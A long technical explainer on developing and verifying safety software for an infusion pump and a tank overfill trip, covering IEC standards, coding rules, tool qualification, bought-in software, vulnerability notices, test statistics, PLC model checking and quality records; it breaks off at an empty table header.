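Plant engineers usually write the trip in a limited variability language, which lets them combine ready-made functions but not write arbitrary code. One such language, ladder logic, looks like the wiring diagrams of the electrical relays that PLCs replaced, so an electrician can follow it. In another, the function block diagram, the engineer connects boxes, each representing a function. For the tank, one block converts the current into metres, and another compares the result with 7.0. A timer block detects five seconds of invalid signal. An "or" block combines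 these with the manual shutdown button, and a latch keeps the valve closed until an operator resets it.

A full variability language, such as C, lets a programmer do anything the processor can do, including overwriting memory by accident or starting a loop that never ends. IEC 61511 covers application programs written in limited variability languages, but programs written in a full variability language have to follow Part 3 of IEC 61508, with its tables of techniques for each SIL. The requirements for limited languages are lighter because the PLC's maker has already developed the blocks, and the software that runs them, under IEC 61508. The tank's engineers only have to show that they chose and connected the blocks correctly.

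The limited language does not protect against a wrong specification. An engineer can set the conversion block to 0 to 8 m as easily in function blocks as in C. IEC's draft of Part 3 grades its advice by whether a system's functions are fixed, limited or open, and within each of these by whether the engineer is configuring or programming.

Pump developers have no standard set of blocks to draw on, so they mostly write C or C++ and follow coding rules that restrict how they use the language. The best-known set, MISRA C, began in the British car industry. It bans recursion (a function calling itself) and requesting memory while the program is running, because both make it hard to prove that memory will not run out. Other rules cover features of C that surprise even experienced programmers.

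One such surprise could defeat the pump's dose check. Suppose the software stores the rate in tenths of a millilitre an hour and the concentration in tenths of a milligram per millilitre, and multiplies them as 16-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 65,535. For 655.4 ml an hour of the usual morphine bag, the calculation should be:

6,554 × 10 = 65,540 hundredths of a milligram, or 655.4 mg an hour

The processor has no room for the number 65,540, so it drops 65,536 and keeps 4, which the software reads as 0.04 mg an hour. The hard limit of 10 mg therefore does not block the setting. The limit fails in this way at all 100 possible settings from 655.4 to 665.3 ml an hour. The tests of PUMP-112 at 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 20 mg an hour all pass. A test at the pump's maximum of 999 ml an hour also passes, because the wrong result of 343.64 mg still exceeds the limit.

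In C, the error can remain even if the programmer stores the result in a 32-bit variable, because the multiplication has already lost the extra digits. A MISRA C rule forbids this assignment, and a checking tool finds it in seconds. Teams may deviate from many of the rules if they record the reason, so an assessor reads the list of deviations as well as the tool's report.

### Development tools and the compiler

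A faulty tool can put an error into a correct program. IEC 61508 divides the tools that developers use into three classes, according to the damage a fault in them could do:

| Class | What a fault in the tool can do | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable program | Text editor, tool for storing requirements | Suitable for the job |
| T2 | Hide an existing error | Test runner, tool that checks MISRA C rules | A specification or manual; an assessment of how far the team relies on the tool and how it could fail |
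| T3 | Put an error into the program | Compiler, code generator | Everything for T2, plus evidence that the tool meets its specification, or measures that control its failures |

Railway engineers use the same classes, and *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) quotes the railway standard's definitions of T2 and T3. It describes ProB, a checking tool that companies use as T2 in railway projects. Its developers hope it will reach T3, and they plan, among other things, to run it on two independent implementations of its programming language and use a result only when both agree.

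A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, is clearly a T3 tool. The pump's manufacturer can collect a history of successful use, run a large set of test programs through the compiler, and then test the pump with the compiled code that will ship. This evidence applies only to one version of the compiler with one set of options, so developers do not update it mid-project without good reason.

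A company that buys a "qualified" compiler is still fully responsible for its qualification, and each qualification applies to a specific application, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), which discusses car and aviation standards. The supplier can help by providing a kit of test reports, error lists and instructions.

Nuclear engineers have gone furthest. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe the tools with which Framatome turns function block diagrams into programs for reactor shutdown systems. Engineers draw the diagram from more than 100 tested block types, and the remaining steps run without any human intervention:

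1. A generator translates the diagram into a restricted form of C.
2. A separate program compares the C text with the diagram. It checks that every block, input, output and connection has an exact counterpart, and that each block runs before the blocks that use its result. This checker shares no source code with the generator, so the same fault is unlikely to be in both.
3. CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program, produces the instructions for the processor.

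The proof does not cover small parts of CompCert, so the guarantee is incomplete. CompCert also produces slower code than ordinary compilers because it lacks some of their optimisations, each of which would have to be proved correct before being added. Berard and Kreckel found that it copied signals inefficiently in a pattern that the generator produces constantly, and they extended a version of the compiler to handle that pattern.

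A pump maker could license CompCert for its own C code, but few small companies would build the other steps. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 adds a separate annex of requirements for these tools. The same questions apply to tools that use AI to write code.

### Bought-in software in a medical device

The pump's operating system is SOUP, software of unknown provenance. The term covers generally available components that nobody developed for medical devices, and also a manufacturer's own old code if it lacks adequate development records. IEC 62304 does not forbid SOUP in class C, but it attaches duties to it:

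| Duty | Classes | Example for the pump's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component by name, maker and version | A, B, C | One line in the configuration list |
| State what the device needs from it | B, C | It starts the motor control every 10 milliseconds, at most 1 millisecond late |
| State which hardware and software it needs | B, C | Processor model, 64 kilobytes of memory |
| Evaluate the maker's published list of faults, if a failure could contribute to a hazardous situation | B, C | See below |
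| Plan how to handle upgrades, fixes and the end of support | A, B, C | A named person reads the maker's notices every month |

The evaluation is the most valuable of these duties. Suppose the maker lists a timer that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number and jumps back to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days. This matters little in most products, but a pump on mains power in intensive care could run that long. If the motor control is then waiting for a time that the timer never reaches, the infusion stops without an alarm. The team has to find a remedy, such as replacing the component, changing how its own code compares times, or making the pump request a restart between patients.

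The standard requires the team to evaluate at least the list of known faults that the supplier publishes, so a supplier who publishes little gives the team little to evaluate. A popular open-source project, by contrast, may have thousands of open reports, many of them wrong or irrelevant. The standard also does not require the team to reconstruct a component's missing design documents. The evidence for SOUP in a class C pump therefore consists mainly of the stated needs, the fault evaluation and the team's own tests.

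### Certified equipment and prior use in plants

A plant operator has two options for each device in the trip, and the easier is to buy one certified to IEC 61508. The certificate counts only if the engineers follow the device's safety manual, which might require a particular firmware version, a yearly test or a setting that sends the output to the safe state after a detected fault.

The second route is prior use, in which the operator shows from experience that a device is suitable. IEC 61511 requires evidence about the maker's quality system, the exact version of the device, and its performance in a similar environment. Prior use suits sensors and valves, which plants own in large numbers. A general-purpose PLC can qualify only up to SIL 2, and only with further evidence about its software, which is a good reason to buy a certified one.

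The amount of experience required is larger than most people expect. Suppose the company has used 40 level transmitters of one model for five years, or 200 device-years, and has found no dangerous failure. IEC 61511 asks for failure rates at a confidence level of at least 70%. The highest rate that fits the record at that level is:

−ln(0.3) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.006 failures per year

With a yearly test, a failed transmitter goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so its PFD is about 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.003. That is more than half of the 0.005 allowed for the whole trip, and the valve usually needs the largest share. Testing the transmitter every three months would reduce its PFD to 0.00075. The calculation depends on staff having recorded every failure and on the maker not having changed the transmitter's software.

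### Software bills of materials and the FDA's cybersecurity duties

A list of bought-in parts also helps defend against attackers. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, giving the supplier and version of each and, ideally, the components it contains.

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, for every new "cyber device". This broadly means a device with software that can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must also submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release, and must design and maintain the device so that there is reasonable assurance of its security. The FDA's guidance recommends further documents, including a threat model, which describes how an attacker could reach each part of the device,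 and reports of tests in which specialists try to break in.

The FDA reissued this guidance on 4 February 2026, two days after the QMSR took effect. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the new version replaces the one from June 2025 and refers manufacturers to ISO 13485, particularly its clauses on design and development and on risk management, instead of the old US design rules. The cybersecurity work hardly changed, but a pump maker should now be able to show an inspector where its threat model and SBOM fit into its ISO 13485 procedures.

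Plant operators have no equivalent right to an SBOM from their suppliers, though they can demand one in a purchase contract. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which exempts medical devices, is due to require makers of PLCs and other connected products to draw one up from December 2027, but they will not have to publish it.

### The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language for web pages, released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports a severity of 9.2 out of 10 and says details had leaked before the planned announcement. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and operators spent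 the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP.

Plenty of industrial products contain a small web server for their settings pages, which can run PHP. Many people who work with control systems assumed that those systems did not use it, as PJCoyle (2026) observed in *PHP Fallout in Control Systems*. Kovacs (2026), in *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, lists Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB among the companies that confirmed affected products. CERT@VDE's security notice *WAGO* (2026) names nine families of controllers and operating panels from the German maker WAGO. Owners could protect them by switching off the web server until they could install new firmware or a patch.

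Philips' *Security Advisories* (2026) shows device makers how unneeded third-party software can remain in their products. PHP came with a brain-scan analysis function in some of Philips' image-processing systems. In one of these systems, field investigations found PHP even at hospitals that had never licensed or used the function, and removing PHP did not affect the function. Another product was not vulnerable, but its installation package still contained old PHP files, which Philips advised customers to delete.

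A list of the components that each feature needs would have missed these cases. An SBOM has to list what the installer puts on the machine, so the maker has to generate it from the finished software rather than the design documents. It also has to include components bundled inside other components. For example, the flaw that Philips reported five days later in Node.js, another component for web software, was in a decoder that Node.js bundles. Even with a complete SBOM to show where a flaw might be, somebody still has to decide whether an attacker can reach it.

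This work is now routine. Between 9 October and 24 November 2026, Philips published ten notices about flaws in other companies' products, and three of them listed affected Philips products.

On 2 December 2026, Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) described about 40 vulnerabilities in CODESYS, a software family that includes the runtime executing the control program in many PLCs. According to the CODESYS vendor, about 1,000 device types from more than 500 manufacturers use the software. The worst flaw allows an attacker without a password to take over the controller. If the runtime is part of a PLC's firmware, the plant operator has to wait for the PLC's maker to update it.

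An attacker who controls the PLC may also control the values on the operators' screens, so the process could become dangerous while the display looks normal. Limes Security notes that independent safety systems can limit the damage. At the tank, a hijacked control system could keep the inlet open and report a level of 5 m, but the trip would still close its own valve at 7.0 m, provided it shares neither the vulnerable runtime nor an open connection.

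### The options for a small pump maker and a plant operator

| Option | Main cost | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump:** one processor with a small operating system sold with safety documents | Licence; the team writes the screen and network code itself | Supplier's documents, coding-rule checks, own tests |
| **Pump:** one processor with Linux | Free software, but much effort to justify it in class C and to follow its flaws | Almost entirely the team's own work |
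| **Pump:** motor control and nurse's screen on one processor, network software on another | Extra hardware in every pump; one more interface to specify and test | Supplier's documents for the first processor, proof of separation for the second |
| **Tank:** certified safety PLC with function blocks | Higher purchase price | Certificate, safety manual, tests of the connections and settings |
| **Tank:** general-purpose PLC under prior use | Cheaper PLC, but years of records and a software assessment | The operator's own records |
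| **Tank:** electronic switch without a program | Cheap, but offers few diagnostics and no event log | Failure records and regular tests |

The purchase price of bought-in software is a poor guide to what it will cost the pump maker. If a Linux system contains 300 components, each with two published flaws a year, and an engineer needs an hour to assess each flaw, the work takes 600 hours a year, or 15 working weeks, for as long as hospitals use the pump. With ten components it would take 20 hours. A small firm that needs Linux for its network functions should run it on a separate processor. The firm still has to read the flaw notices, but it can settle most of them quickly because the flawed code cannot reach the motor.

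Writing a single trip in C is uneconomic for a plant operator. A certified PLC is the usual choice, particularly where several trips can share it. For a single tank, the electronic switch is worth considering seriously. HSE advises companies to prefer simple technology for high-integrity protection, and a device that compares one current with one limit has no firmware to update and no network port. But the rest of TANK-01, including the timed bypass and the alarm for a valve that has not closed, would then need relays and timers, all of which have to be tested.

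## Testing the software and showing that the testing was enough

A team that uses a certified PLC or a well-documented operating system must still test its own code and decide when to stop. The standards list test types for each class or SIL. The team can also calculate the number of tests statistically, but for many safety requirements that number is too high to reach.

### From single functions to the finished product

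Teams test small parts before large ones because a wrong result has fewer possible causes in a single function than in a finished pump.

| Level | What the tester checks | Example from the pump | Duty under IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One function on its own | The function that compares a dose rate with the limit | Classes B and C |
| Integration | Several parts working together | Keypad, dose check and motor control | Classes B and C |
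| System | The complete software against every requirement | All rows of PUMP-112 on the final hardware | All classes |
| Validation | The finished pump with its users | Nurses program it on a simulated ward | None, but ISO 13485 requires it |

IEC 62304 does not prescribe how to verify a software unit. A manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria beforehand, but may then run the unit, have a colleague review it, or use a tool that analyses the code without running it. The extra criteria for class C, such as fault handling and behaviour at boundary values, are hard to check by reading alone, so most teams write automated tests. If a system test reveals an error, the team corrects it and repeats the tests that the correction could affect.

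### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. It is good at exposing gaps in testing. For example, if no test has run the code that handles a damaged dose limit, nobody knows whether that code works.

Full coverage is much weaker evidence. Suppose the pump's dose check makes one decision: whether the dose rate exceeds the limit. Tests at 10.0 and 10.1 mg an hour run every statement and take both branches, so coverage is 100%, but they miss the 16-bit multiplication error. Boundary testing finds that error only if the tester looks for boundaries in the arithmetic as well as in the requirement, and so tests 655.3 and 655.4 ml an hour.

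Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot the row about a damaged limit, the tests can execute every statement without exposing the omission. Statement coverage means even less for a trained model, which learned its behaviour from data.

IEC 62304 sets no coverage figure for any class, so the manufacturer chooses one and defends it to the reviewer. Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades test techniques by SIL (R means recommended, HR highly recommended):

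| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that enter every function | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that show the effect of each condition (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |
| Tests at boundary values | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Leaving out the latch, the decision in the tank's trip is:

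close the valve if ((level high or signal invalid) and no bypass) or button pressed

| Test | Level high | Signal invalid | Bypass on | Button pressed | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | stays open |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | closes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | closes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | stays open |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | closes |

Tests 1 and 2 alone cover both branches. Comparing tests 2 and 4 shows the effect of the bypass, and only test 5 shows that the button still works during a bypass, as TANK-01 requires. A tester can run all 16 combinations of four conditions, but 20 conditions have more than a million combinations, for which MC/DC may need only 21 tests.

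### Independence of the tester

Programmers who misread a requirement will repeat the misreading in their tests. The programmers of Kletz's reactor would have tested for steady outputs, but a process engineer writing the tests might have expected a steady temperature and found the conflict.

For the pump, the requirement for an independent tester comes from IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, which does not allow anyone to be responsible for validating their own design. IEC 62304 has no such requirement. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets how independent the functional safety assessor must be at each SIL. At SIL 1, an independent person is enough. SIL 2 requires an independent person or, if the design is new or complex, a separate department. SIL 3 requires a separate department or organisation, and SIL 4 always requires a separate organisation.

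A separate test department does not help much if its testers take their expected results from the program. A tester who runs the dose check at 655.4 ml an hour, sees that the pump accepts the rate and records "accepted" as the expected result has written a test that the faulty program will pass. The tester should work out the expected result from PUMP-112 before running anything.

### Integration tests with injected faults

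Most of the code in safety software deals with situations that seldom arise, so testers have to create them:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **Pump:** the record system repeats an order after the nurse has stopped the infusion | The pump ignores the repeat |
| **Pump:** a prescription arrives with a wrong checksum | The class C software rejects it |
| **Pump:** the operating system's millisecond timer starts one minute before it jumps back to zero | The infusion continues through the jump |
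| **Pump:** a special test version runs the motor at 100 ml an hour when the nurse has set 2 | The second processor cuts the power within 10 seconds |
| **Tank:** a technician disconnects the transmitter | The valve closes after 5 seconds and the alarm sounds |
| **Tank:** the trip's transmitter keeps sending 5.0 m while the tank fills | The alarm sounds when the two level readings differ by more than 0.2 m, after about 4 minutes |
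| **Tank:** a technician blocks the valve open and triggers the trip | The alarm sounds 3 minutes after the command |

Moving the timer's starting point saves the tester from waiting 49.7 days. In the motor test, the tester should also measure how much of the drug would reach the patient. In ten seconds at 100 ml an hour, the pump delivers 0.28 ml, which contains 0.28 mg of morphine if the usual bag is used, or about eight minutes' worth of the prescribed dose. That amount of morphine is harmless, but the same volume of a stronger drug may not be, so the 10-second limit also needs a justification.

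Two faults can also occur at once. Twenty single faults make 190 pairs, and few teams test them all. Testers usually choose the pairs that seem plausible from the hazard analysis, such as a sensor fault during a bypass, when technicians are handling the sensor.

### Factory, site and proof tests at a plant

A plant's software, sensors and valves are connected only late in the project, so the company that programs the PLC first runs a factory acceptance test in its own workshop, usually with the plant owner's engineers present. Current sources replace the transmitters, and lamps replace the valves. The testers go through the cause-and-effect table and run tests that would be slow or dangerous on site, such as cutting the power in the middle of a bypass.

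The site acceptance test follows installation and covers what testers could only simulate in the workshop: the wiring, the transmitter's range and the real valve. A valve that closes in two minutes on a bench may need four against a moving column of petrol, which would exceed the three-minute limit in TANK-01. The results normally contribute to the validation that IEC 61511 requires before the trip goes into service.

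The trip then sits idle, perhaps for decades, while its valve corrodes. A proof test at fixed intervals looks for failures that nobody would notice until the trip has to act. As with the level transmitter, the PFD of a device depends on its rate λ of dangerous hidden failures and the number of years T between tests:

PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

For a valve with 0.008 such failures a year and a yearly test, this gives 0.004. The transmitter from the prior-use example, tested every three months, adds 0.00075. The total, 0.00475, is just under the trip's limit of 0.005.

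This assumes that the test finds every failure. A technician who watches the valve close can see that it moves but not whether it seals. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years:

0.9 × 0.008 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.008 × 5 = 0.0036 + 0.004 = 0.0076

The valve's PFD alone now exceeds the limit for the whole trip, and more than half of it comes from failures the test cannot detect. Testing the valve every six months and overhauling it every two years would reduce its PFD to 0.0026.

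Proof tests are of almost no use for checking the program, because it does not wear out. A technician who simulates a reading of 7.0 m every spring for 20 years is only repeating the first year's test of the program.

### How many tests would be enough

To find out how reliable a program is, testers need many different demands, each a situation in which the trip has to act. If every demand has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the trip survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it does survive them all. If a trip with a PFD of p or worse would have managed that less than 5% of the time, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p. For a confidence level C, the number of demands without a failure is:

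n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| PFD to be shown | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (limit of SIL 2) | 299 | 459 |
| 0.005 (the tank's trip) | 598 | 919 |
| 0.001 (limit of SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 (limit of SIL 4) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testers cannot wait for real demands, because the tank produces only one in about 100 years. If they raise the real level and need an hour for each demand, 598 demands take 25 days around the clock and 29,956 take more than three years. Simulated signals are much faster, but they test only the PLC and its program, which are allowed only part of the trip's PFD. The valve accounts for 0.0026 and the transmitter for 0.00075, which leaves 0.00165 for the PLC and its program. Showing that they meet this figure at 95% confidence takes 1,815 demands, about three times as many as for the whole trip.

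The formula holds only if the demands are realistic and independent, the program stays the same throughout, and the testers notice every failure. Suppose one real demand in 50 comes just after a bypass has ended, and a programming error makes the trip fail in exactly that situation. The true PFD is then 0.02, four times the limit. If the testers never try this situation, the trip passes all 598 tests. If they include it as often as it occurs in real operation, the chance of passing all the tests is about six in a million.

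Tests on a simulator can also miss an error if the simulator shares it. If the simulated transmitter uses the same wrong range of 0 to 8 m as the PLC, the trip passes its test at every level, as it did with the technician's test current. A simulated pump that assumes the nominal tubing will never deliver 21% too much. A different person should build the simulator from the supplier's data sheets and compare it with recordings from real equipment.

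If the testers had allowed for one failure in their plan, they would need 947 demands instead of 598 for a PFD of 0.005. A team that finds a failure will usually correct the program and be tempted to restart the count from zero, but the correction may have missed the real cause or introduced another error. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) refers to a more cautious rule from 1997, which keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the correction changed nothing.

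Two calculations give the number of test demands needed to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The first assumes that every probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the second, the assessor states only how likely the PFD is to lie in each of three ranges: below one in a million, from one in a million to 0.0001, and above 0.0001. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits those probabilities.

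| Failures so far | Total demands, all PFDs equally likely | Total demands, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The tenfold gap in the first row comes entirely from what the assessor assumes before testing. If the middle range extends above about 0.0002, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many demands succeed afterwards. Salako and Muhammad's model also treats the demands as independent, and they note earlier findings that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

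Some industries set far stricter targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their best-known paper. To show such a rate at 95% confidence, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In that paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that no available method could establish such a figure. According to Salako and Muhammad, Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in 1993 about life-critical real-time software.

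The tank's SIL 2 trip is within this limit. A SIL 4 program usually is not, and neither is a pump that has to run for millions of hours without a dangerous error. The case for these has to rest on the development methods, on protection outside the software, or on a way of examining the program without sampling.

### Searching every state of a PLC program

Formal verification examines everything a program can do, within a mathematical model of it. Engineers usually use a model checker, which works in three steps:

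1. The tool translates the program into a model that contains its variables, their possible values and the way each scan changes them.
2. The engineer states a property that must always hold, for example: "If the level is 7.0 m or above and the bypass is off at the end of a scan, the valve command is 'close' at the end of the same scan."
3. The tool searches every state that the model can reach. If one violates the property, it prints the sequence of inputs that leads there, called a counterexample.

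PLCs suit this method because they read all inputs at the start of a scan and hold them constant until its end. The difficulty is the number of states. If the tank's PLC stores the level as a 16-bit number and reads three switches, each scan has 65,536 × 8 possible inputs. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, the timers for the invalid signal, the valve and the bypass count to 50, 1,800 and 12,000. Multiplying the possible inputs by these timer counts gives more than 500 trillion combinations. A good tool reduces this number before it searches, for instance by treating all levels below 6.8 m as one value because the program never distinguishes between them.

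*PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes the tool that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed for its own controllers and released publicly in 2020. Engineers fill in the blanks of a prepared sentence, much like the property above, instead of writing formulas, and the tool passes the simplified model to one of several model checkers. It can also turn a counterexample into an input file for a simulator or a real PLC, so that the programmer can watch the program fail. In 2022 it supported between 25% and 66% of the instructions in Siemens's two text languages, depending on the language and the PLC family. This covered most of CERN's programs, although some were too large to check in one piece.

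CERN later used PLCverif on a complete safety program for GSI, a German research centre for heavy-ion physics. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams, and has too many possible configurations to test them all. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) report that the work was split among three teams, based on clause 12 of IEC 61511. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. The teams corrected discrepancies until the program matched the formal requirements.

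In CERN's verification projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers had wanted, but they had not written it down. In a typical example, one rule switches an output on for one input, another switches it off for a second input, and neither rule covers both inputs arriving together.

TANK-01 has such a gap because it allows a reset below 6.8 m and closes the valve when the signal is invalid, but does not specify which rule takes priority. If the cable is cut, the current drops to 0 mA, which a careless conversion turns into −2.5 m, well below 6.8 m. If the program handles the reset last, a stuck reset button would then keep the trip released while the sensor is disconnected. A tester might never try that combination, but a model checker would cover it because it checks every combination in the model.

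### Bounded and unbounded proofs

Some model checkers search only up to a fixed number of scans. Such a bounded proof can miss errors that take longer to develop. A search of 1,000 scans covers the first 100 seconds of the tank's program, so it would not reach the end of a 20-minute bypass, which comes after 12,000 scans. Engineers often shorten the timers in the model, but then have to argue that the program behaves the same way with the real timers.

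An unbounded proof covers any number of scans. One method, k-induction, has two steps. The tool first shows that the property holds for the first k scans after start-up. It then shows that whenever the property holds for k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. Together, these steps cover all scans. The second step also includes states that the program can never reach, so it sometimes fails for a correct program, and the tool then reports "unknown".

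Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, apply k-induction to text programs and to ladder logic, which PLCverif does not accept. Their tool gave the expected verdict on all 18 small programs. They compared its speed with that of nuXmv, one of the model checkers that PLCverif can use for unbounded proofs. Without timers, both took less than 0.1 seconds. With two timer variables, ESBMC-PLC+ took at most 0.2 seconds and nuXmv took more than 85. With eight, nuXmv had not finished after two minutes.

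nuXmv is slower because, in the modes the researchers used, it has to work through the 32,768 values each timer can take, whereas ESBMC-PLC+ handles them together in one formula. This is an advantage for programs like the tank's. But they translated the programs for nuXmv with their own tool, without the simplifications that PLCverif makes first, so the figures do not show how much slower PLCverif itself would be.

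### When the model differs from the controller

A proof applies to a model of the program, and the translation from program to model may contain errors. A month after *ESBMC-PLC+*, the same researchers published *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), which checks their group's translation of ladder logic. They wrote a second, executable definition of the language and compared its timers and counters, scan by scan, with code that runs on real open-source PLCs. They then ran 13 programs through both the new definition and the translation and got the same verdict for ten.

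The three disagreements all came from how the verifier handled timers. In one program, a timer keeps a staircase light on after a person has left, which breaks the program's stated rule. The verifier skipped the timer and reported that the program was safe. For two versions of a traffic light, it let the timers take any value and reported that both directions could be green at once, which cannot happen with real timers. A false "safe" result is more serious than a false alarm, because it could go straight into the file that an assessor reads, while a false alarm takes an engineer an afternoon.

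The earlier set of 18 programs also included traffic lights with timers, so at least one of the "expected" verdicts may have been a false alarm that happened to match its label. An older version of the tool ignored timers in the graphical programs. One traffic light's orange lamp therefore never came on in the model, and every rule about the lamp held only for that reason.

Proprietary functions pose a similar problem. The GSI program used Siemens functions whose code Siemens keeps secret, so the CERN team had to write replacements. They ran each function in Siemens's simulator, recorded how it responded, and checked that their version responded the same way. One replacement was about 100 lines long. These tests show that the original and the replacement agree in every situation the team simulated, but not whether they agree in others.

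Verification also depends on how the hardware is modelled. Most PLC verifiers assume that integers never overflow, so they would "prove" the pump's dose check correct despite its 16-bit multiplication. Adding only the 16-bit limit can produce false warnings. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) did this for 123 programs in *ESBMC-Arduino* and got 54 overflow warnings, all false, because the tool had tried sensor values that the hardware cannot produce. When they restricted each input to the range of its converter, typically 0 to 1,023, all 54 warnings disappeared.

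### Proofs of the wrong property

Even with a correct translation, an unbounded proof is useless if the property does not describe what the plant needs. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) uses pairs of tank programs as test cases, one normal and one sabotaged. The obvious property, that the valves are never in a forbidden combination, held for every sabotaged program. The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and added a loop that never ends once a sensor reaches a certain value, so the PLC stops controlling anything.

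The property suggested above for the tank has the same weakness. It describes the end of each scan, so a scan that never ends cannot violate it. The engineers need a second property stating that every scan finishes. PLCs also have a watchdog timer that detects overlong scans, and the factory test should confirm that the watchdog closes the valve.

A badly chosen property can also make a correct program fail verification. One error reported in *ESBMC-PLC+* involved a program that, according to the paper's description, runs motor A, waits, then switches A off and B on. The property forbade B from running while A was off, which is the state the sequence is meant to reach. The tool correctly found a violation, but the mistake seems to be in the property.

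Even sensible properties usually cover only part of a program's behaviour. For *K-ESBMC*, the researchers planted 60 small faults in two programs, such as an inverted contact or a missing condition. Forty of them changed what the program did, but the properties supplied with the programs caught only 11. In a second set of programs, properties written to observe each feature caught 32 of 73 faults.

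Engineers can test their own properties in the same way, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the program. For the tank, they could change the trip point to 7.5 m, invert the bypass, remove the sensor-fault timer and let the latch release by itself, running the model checker after each change. If the program still passes, no property covers the requirement in TANK-01 that the change broke.

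## Keeping the required records while working in short cycles

An inspector will give little weight to a test result unless the team can show who ran the test, on which version of the software and against which requirement. Under a quality management system, a company must keep such evidence for all its work, from the first plan to the last complaint. Programmers who add features in cycles of one or two weeks often feel that this record keeping slows them down. How much it slows them depends mostly on how the company produces the records.

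### The records behind one feature

Suppose the manufacturer is still developing the pump and adds the soft limit of 5 mg an hour for morphine, which nurses can override after a warning. The new requirement becomes PUMP-113. The ISO 13485 clause numbers in the table follow FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual for the agency's investigators.

| Record | Content for the soft limit | Clause |
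|---|---|---|
| Development plan | Who builds the feature, who reviews it and at which points | 7.3.2 |
| Competence records | The programmer's training in the coding rules, the tester's in measuring flow | 6.2 |
| Risk file | Wrong rates between the two limits; nurses who get used to confirming warnings | 7.1 |
| Design input | PUMP-113, with its approval | 7.3.3 |
| Design output | Detailed design and code | 7.3.4 |
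| Design review | Who took part, what they objected to, what they decided | 7.3.5 |
| Verification | Test results, with the versions of software and equipment | 7.3.6 |
| Validation | How 15 nurses dealt with the warning on a simulated ward | 7.3.7 |
| Supplier control | Why the company trusts the laboratory that ran the nurse study | 7.4.1 |
| Transfer | Proof that the factory loads the right version | 7.3.8 |
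| Corrective action | See below | 8.5.2 |
| Design file | An index that leads to everything above | 7.3.10 |

These need not be twelve documents, and most of them can cover many features at once.

A corrective action differs from a repair in that it addresses the cause of an error. Suppose a tester sets the soft limit to 50 mg an hour and the hard limit to 10, and the software accepts both, although a soft limit above the hard one can never produce a warning. Changing the code repairs this feature. For the corrective action, the team asks why nobody had considered this case and finds that its requirements template has no line for the permitted range of a setting. It adds the line, searches older requirements for the same gap, and checks some months later whether the error has recurred.

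The tank's engineers keep comparable records under IEC 61511: a safety plan, the safety requirements specification, proof of their competence, and reports of each check and test. Because the plant needs only one trip, they usually compile this file once and then maintain it for decades.

### Who examines the records, and when

| | FDA investigator (pump) | Notified body (pump) | Functional safety assessor (tank) |
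|---|---|---|---|
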